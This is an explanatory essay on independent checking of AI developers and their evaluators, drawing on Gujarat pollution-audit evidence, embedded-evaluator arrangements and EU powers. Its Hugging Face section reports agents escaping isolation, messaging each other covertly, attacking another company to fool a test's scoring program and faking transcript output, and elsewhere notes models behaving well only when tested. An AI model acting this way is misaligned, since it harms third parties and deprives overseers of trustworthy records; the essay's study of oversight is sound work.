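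In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can end up taking the blame, even though the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

A 2018 crash in Arizona shows both the strength and the limits of her argument. An Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also found that the software had failed to identify Herzberg correctly, that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving, and that the company had a poor safety culture. Prosecutors decided not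 to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

Calling Vasquez a crumple zone does not clear her of fault, because she was not doing her job. The objection is that she alone faced criminal charges, even though decades of research on monitoring gave Uber reason to expect this kind of lapse. Experiments suggest that the public makes similar judgements. In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, people read about crashes in cars driven jointly by a person and a machine. When both had made a mistake, participants blamed the person more than the machine.

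Reducing the blame on operators may also make them check less carefully. Students in the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made fewer errors when they had to account for their accuracy. Gitau suggests that doctors should document that they have confirmed an AI recommendation before it enters a patient's record. This might make some of them think again, but it would also produce a signed statement that a hospital could use against a doctor who had 30 seconds for each case.

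Elish's idea fits Horizon almost exactly, since the subpostmasters operated the terminals and took the blame for what the software did. In Robodebt and the Dutch scandal, the blame fell on the subjects of the decisions, who did not operate anything. Protecting an agency's own staff from unfair blame would not have helped those people.

A fairer arrangement would make each party answer for what it could have known and changed. The official would answer for missing a plain contradiction in a file she had time to read, and the director for how many files she was given. Neither the official nor the claimant could have discovered that the system misread one clinic's certificates, but the agency could have compared refusals across clinics, and the supplier may have had reports of the same fault from another customer. The agency's contract should therefore require the supplier to hand over its fault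 records. Anyone who appeals against a refusal should be able to see those records without suing for them, as the subpostmasters had to.

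## Who checks the companies that build and run AI overseers

A supplier's fault records contain only the faults it looked for and wrote down. The company behind the benefits agency's reviewing system chose the tests, holds the results and would lose sales if it published poor results. Someone has to check the company, which raises the guardian problem again. Even an honest company can miss faults, because engineers who get a good result have little reason to try a harder test, and outsiders can't tell which tests they didn't run.

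Like any overseer, an outside checker needs access to the evidence, the competence to understand it and the power to act on it, though someone who reads its report may hold that power instead. It must also be independent, meaning that its income and future work don't depend on what it finds.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on auditor independence comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures pollutants in air and water. The regulator certifies audit teams and renews their certificates every two years. No firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught cheating can lose its certificate.

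But the plants choose and pay their auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

The economists and the regulator changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, for two years. These plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. An auditor who lied routinely could therefore lose 17,500 rupees an audit, and a plant that wanted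 to keep buying false reports would have had to make up the difference.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-checked plants in both groups.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid centrally |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

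The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. About a third of the readings that auditors called compliant under the old rules were false, compared with about one in 12 under the new ones. Some auditors still invented numbers under the new rules. For airborne particles, 39% of auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new rules. The reform therefore did not succeed just by attracting more honest auditors.

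About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. The drop came mostly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator used its powers. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those to readings just above it. Plants seem to have cut pollution only where they expected an accurate report to get them punished.

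The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started making deals with the auditors they checked.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies also choose who evaluates them and largely set the terms. When METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The approval requirement doesn't show the findings were wrong. But the Gujarat audit firms changed their reports when the terms of their work changed, so an evaluator's good character is not much of a safeguard.

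A public body could collect fees from AI developers, assign evaluators and pay for re-checks. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment, because only a few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models and each may need months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has much to learn about a client.

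Repeating a measurement is in one way easier with AI, because a saved copy of a model does not change between tests. But while Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI overseer will let serious mistakes through. Two evaluators could therefore get the same result because they used the same poor test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure results mean much outside the settings tested.

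Gujarat's auditors also announced their visits, so a plant could run its cleaning equipment just for the day. A model that detects a test can similarly behave well only while it is being tested, and a second evaluator who uses the same test will not discover this.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack software when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done it mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

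OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood researcher examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is unusually open about the terms of the investigation. OpenAI planned a two-day visit and later extended it to six days over three visits. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

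OpenAI also limited the investigation's scope. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended or whether the planned repairs were adequate (Greenblatt, 2026). It also left out other unsanctioned message boards, which agents had used during training since May. Someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's systems would want to know about the safeguards at least as much as about the agents' reasoning.

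The agents had also tried to falsify the record. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked output, though the investigators saw only small, obvious tests of the technique. A company's records of an AI system may therefore be unreliable even when it hands over everything it has.

The investigators took no fee, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they said the report noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They changed the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented, and acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. They stood by their findings, and OpenAI did not have to let them in. Still, even an unpaid investigator who hopes to be invited back has a weaker version of the Gujarat auditor's motive.

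### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

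Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. This is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, with a business partnership added, though Faculty may still do an excellent job. An open letter from evaluators says that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled, and is discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money.

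On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms in the table come from the announcements thezvi quotes in the blog commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
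| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

These assessors can see much more than someone who tests a finished model from outside, but thezvi points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. They also have less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet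 exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The rules on talking to staff are more worrying. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee therefore cannot report a problem through Apollo without OpenAI finding out.

Shortly before the programme began, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more reluctant to talk to an assessor.

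Apollo negotiated some useful protections. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which at least lets readers see where evidence is missing. A Gujarat regulator could not see this, because invented readings hid the gaps.

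Anthropic seems to set different terms for different evaluators. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. Evaluators therefore have the least protection when they are new, which is also when they have the strongest reason to please the company.

### Voluntary promises and state laws

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The one-page document does not explain how the reviews should work, so a company could apparently keep its promise by hiring a friendly auditor and giving it little to look at. The accord is voluntary, so nobody has the power to penalise a company that ignores it.

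Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California's approach includes a registry of auditors. Each addresses a weakness of the accord. A legal duty prevents a company from cancelling an audit when it expects bad news, and a registry can exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors. But Gujarat had compulsory yearly audits and certified auditors when almost a third of pollution readings were falsely reported as compliant. The accuracy of audits there depended on who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether anyone repeated the measurements. A state with a registry could assign auditors from it and pay them from a common fund.

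An annual audit also leaves long gaps. The agents in the Hugging Face incident set up their main message board and attacked another company within a few days. After the incident, METR proposed that companies log misbehaviour by their AI systems as it occurs and investigate the worst cases in depth. The Decoder reports that independent researchers would ideally carry out these investigations or at least review them.

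States can also go to court. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order a company to produce documents it would not show an outsider it had invited in, which is how the subpostmasters got Fujitsu's records. But a lawsuit usually begins after the harm and can take years.

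### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself, which may include access to the source code. It can also appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and they must be independent of AI developers. If it finds a serious problem, it can require changes or order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

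In principle, this meets three of the four needs, because the developer does not choose or pay the checker and cannot simply refuse access. The fourth, competence, is less certain because the Commission has to find people who understand the newest models, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

The Act generally excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Commission may therefore have no authority over a prototype that a company uses only internally, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, until the model goes on sale. Embedded evaluators can see such a model but cannot order anyone to stop using it.

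Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. The Decoder reports that he compares this to aircraft inspection. The proposal would create the power to stop a dangerous model, which is missing in the United States, although aircraft inspectors have much better-established tests to rely on.

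### Supervisors that use AI to check AI

A regulator with full access would soon have more evidence than its staff could read. The Hugging Face investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, most of them from a single week, and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. They reported that the agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, as saying that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

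Regulators may have to use such tools. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study supported by Microsoft, argues that reviewing events afterwards is a poor way to manage risk when AI systems make and carry out decisions by themselves. It also points out that knowledge is scattered along the supply chain. The developer of the benefits agency's reviewing system may know that the system struggles with scanned documents, and the agency knows that one clinic sends only scans, but neither has both facts. A supervisor with access to both sets of records could connect the two facts, and software could help it search.

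The best software for the job may come from the companies under supervision. In the Hugging Face inquiry, an early example, OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models and unusually high usage limits so that they could get through the data. Its models were presumably used for much of the reading. Nothing suggests that this distorted the findings, but a regulator in the same position would have reason to worry. The company could withdraw the tool or raise its price, and might be able to see what the regulator was searching for. The model could also share blind spots with the models it was examining, or rate their work too highly.

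A regulator could use a rival company's model instead, which would keep its questions from the company under investigation. But models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, and the regulator would still depend on the industry. If it ran an openly published model on its own computers, it would not need any company's continued goodwill. That model might be weaker than the ones it checked, but it could still find a false date or a missing file.

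Whichever model it uses, the regulator needs people to check a random sample of the AI's work. If they read 100 of 1,300 transcripts closely and find that the AI missed nothing important, they can be 95% confident only that it missed something important in at most about 37 of the 1,300. They could learn more by planting a few transcripts that contain known misconduct, but neither check would cover transcripts that the company had not handed over.
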